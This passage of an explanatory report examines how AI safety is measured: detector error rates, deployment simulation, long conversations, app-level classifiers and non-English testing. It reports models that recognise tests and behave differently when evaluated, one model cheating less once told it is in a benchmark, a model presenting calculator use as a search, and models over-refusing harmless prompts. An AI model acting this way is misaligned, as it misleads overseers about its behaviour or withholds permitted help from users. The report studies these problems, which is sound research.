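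The detector in the table flags 1.05% of messages, 21 times the true share, so counting alerts would greatly overestimate how common suicidal messages are. Correcting for the errors requires knowing the specificity almost exactly. If it were 99.1% instead of 99%, the detector would raise about 1,000 fewer false alarms, which is twice the number of real cases. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and it has not published its detectors' accuracy.

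A second detector, run only on the flagged messages, could remove many of the false alarms. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first one's, 83% of the messages that both flagged would be real cases. But both detectors would probably mistake the same song lyrics and dark jokes for real cases, which would lower that percentage.

False alarms can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose bad answers to the 495 real cases fall from 20% to 7%, a reduction of 65%, while the judge wrongly marks 1% of answers to the false alarms as bad in both periods. The number of answers marked bad then falls from about 199 to 135, a reduction of only 32%. OpenAI also reported a 65% improvement in actual use, but it did not publish enough detail to show how much such errors affected that figure.

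The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alert does. Showing a crisis banner to someone quoting a song does very little harm, but mistakenly messaging a teenager's parents could do real damage.

Even small rates involve many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This excludes implicit signs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. If the share had not changed since October, that would be about 1.35 million people a week, and failing 1% of them would affect about 13,500.

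### Predicting behaviour before release

OpenAI has tested how well its evaluations predict a model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts undesired replies in 20 categories, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. To check the prediction, the researchers use the same grader to count undesired replies in real traffic after the release.

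They compared this method with the hard prompts that OpenAI reports on in its system cards, looking at kinds of disallowed content whose rate in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation was right 92% of the time about whether the rate would rise or fall, while the hard prompts were right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. This is strong evidence that a better score on a system card does not reliably predict fewer bad answers in real use. The hard prompts are still useful for checking how a model handles rare, severe cases.

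Predicting the actual rates is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, largely because many of the rates had barely changed.

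The researchers also found that rates often changed more from week to week under one model than when a new model replaced it. Changes to the system prompt account for an unknown part of this variation. A single rate for "GPT-5.4 in use" is therefore an average of rates that change over time.

The simulation left out business accounts, the developer interface, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, and OpenAI says the simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Its categories cover rule-breaking but not the quality of permitted medical answers. Outsiders don't have the private conversations it needs. When the team replaced them with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which may still be accurate enough for an independent check.

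### Models that recognise a test

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic and almost 100% of conventional test sets. The test sets OpenAI names as examples are coding benchmarks, so the figure for public sets of harmful prompts could be different. Those prompts may also be easy to recognise, though, because people rarely make a bare request for bomb-making instructions in ordinary use.

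A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Searching a model's output for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases, and a larger share of them with the newer model.

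Recognising a test matters for a model's refusal rate only if it changes the model's answers. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In these long tasks, the model worked as an agent and met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in real use, although a model might be expected to behave better when it recognises a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

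When Hsu and Arnesen then told the models only that this was an evaluation, the success rate did not change significantly. Telling them the test's real purpose raised it substantially, and telling them a false purpose lowered it.

A smaller experiment seems at first to contradict this, but it fits Hsu and Arnesen's explanation quite well, because the prompt revealed what the test measured as well as the fact that it was a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

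Anthropic reports how often recognising a test affects its models' choices, but apparently not in which direction. In its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model had recognised a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that readers can't adjust their confidence in the results without knowing whether the model behaved better or worse, and by how much. This seems right, because the 43% figure is compatible with test scores that are too flattering, too harsh or about correct.

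All of this work is about agents and cheating, so it applies only indirectly to sensitive requests. A model talking to a simulated suicidal user might withdraw too quickly if it treats the conversation as a test of refusal, or help with the farewell letter if it treats it as a test of creative writing. Researchers could check this by running identical conversations with different stated purposes, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, on the grounds that each method has limitations.

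### Long conversations

Most test sets consist of single prompts or short exchanges, but people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. One plausible reason is that a model predicts each reply from everything before it, so after fifty friendly and compliant replies it is likely to produce another. Training demonstrations that consist mainly of short exchanges would do little to counteract this.

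Small risks also add up over a conversation, as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts. If each reply had an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, about 5% of 50-reply conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. With a 5% chance per reply, about 92% would. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models had maintained over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations, but it didn't specify whether this meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. In this example, a 95% rate would mean that about 92% of conversations contained an unsafe reply on the first reading, and 5% on the second. As with OpenAI's other hard tests, neither reading gives a rate for ordinary use.

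Warning signs can also be spread over several conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI reported that in tests across conversations, the share of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but it again left out the underlying rates.

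The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note about a user could make the model treat a later, harmless question as dangerous. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about most users, but the few who are wrongly flagged would hardly affect the average.

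Court cases may eventually provide evidence about long conversations that tests can't provide. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with their son over several months. OpenAI denies responsibility. By February 2026, a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and OpenAI said the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. The company asked people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often omit relevant facts.

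Allegations in a lawsuit are not established facts, and even if proven, they would be limited evidence of how a model generally behaves. A proven case could show what a model wrote to a real person over months, in far more detail than any benchmark. But cases reach court because something terrible happened, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model fails or how often a conversation helps someone.

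### Safeguards outside the model

Researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface that programs use to send it requests. Most people use an app, where the company may add a system prompt, classifiers and crisis banners. Anthropic, for example, told Axios that it uses classifiers to recognise signs of crisis and show sources of support in real time. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. Showing sources of support in the app could make up for this weakness in the models' own replies.

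In *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the replies chatbots give through their consumer interfaces with those they give through their APIs. In February and March 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 30 questions related to suicide, each 100 times through the consumer interface and 100 times through the API. An automated classifier recorded whether each of the 30,000 replies answered the question directly.

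| Risk of the question, as rated by clinicians | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers in the apps |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| High | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| All levels | 77.4% | 62.2% |

The API gave direct answers to the most dangerous questions more than five times as often as the apps did. On their own, the API results would have badly overstated the risk to people using the apps, but they were needed to detect the risk in products that other companies build on the API.

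Cantor and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.09 for the apps, but the overall percentages imply one of about 0.48, so the apps did not answer only a tenth as often. The reported figure is lower partly because it compares the two routes within the same model and level of risk. Its narrow confidence interval, from 0.08 to 0.10, is less informative than it looks because the 30,000 replies come from only 30 questions.

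Transluce, by contrast, used special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare the companies' apps with their developer interfaces. It found that, apart from crisis banners, models were not generally safer in the apps.

Both results could be correct, because Cantor and colleagues sent single questions and counted direct answers, while Transluce judged a range of behaviours in simulated conversations. A classifier or system prompt might well stop a model from answering a blunt question about methods but do little to stop it from helping write a farewell letter after twenty messages. Whether an app's safeguards help therefore seems to depend on the kind of failure, and neither study supports a general rule for converting API results into app results.

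A classifier can make a model's refusal rate almost impossible to interpret, as happened with Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that classifiers screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. A flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. Through the API, the user got a refusal unless they had chosen to let the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 try instead. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered automatically, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log. The same classifier decision could therefore count as a refusal in one test and an ordinary answer in another.

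Vals AI's two sets of scores sometimes differed widely. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the substitute answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, so at least 37% of the questions must have triggered a refusal. On the firm's overall index, which has few such questions, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

If a classifier blocks a share $b$ of prompts and the model refuses a share $m$ of those that reach it, the user meets a refusal rate of

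$$R = b + (1-b)\,m$$

In the OR-Bench results for Opus 5, $b$ is 17.4% and $R$ is 23.6%, so $m$ is 6.2/82.6, or 7.5%. We don't know how the model would have responded to the blocked prompts, so without the classifier it could have refused anywhere from 6.2% to 23.6% of the whole set. A company can also change $R$ by adjusting its classifiers, without retraining the model.

### Languages other than English

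OpenAI tested GPT-4's safeguards mostly in English. It has since taken advice from clinicians who between them have practised in 60 countries, but it did not break down its October 2025 results by language.

Recent tests in other languages give some reason for concern, though they rarely isolate the effect of language. In the January 2026 tests by Ma and colleagues, all five models gave fewer safe answers on Flames, a Chinese set, than on ALERT. The gaps ranged from 12 to 16 percentage points, even for Doubao and Qwen, which Chinese companies developed. But the two sets contain different prompts, and those in Flames may be harder. The automated judge could also be less accurate in one language than in the other. A fair comparison would use translations of the same prompts and check the judge's ratings against those of native speakers.

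Before any further tuning in the 2026 Arabic study, the Arabic models ALLaM and Fanar refused far more of the harmless prompts than Llama and the two Qwen models did. A model built for a particular language can evidently be more cautious in that language than a general model, perhaps because its developers set stricter rules.

An average over all users can hide a serious problem in a less common language. Suppose 2% of conversations are in a language in which the model fails ten times as often as in the others. This raises the overall failure rate by only 18%, which is well within the typical error of OpenAI's deployment simulation. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 2,000 in that language. If the sample contained no failures, the upper limit on the overall failure rate would be 0.003%, but the limit for that language would be 0.15%, fifty times as high.
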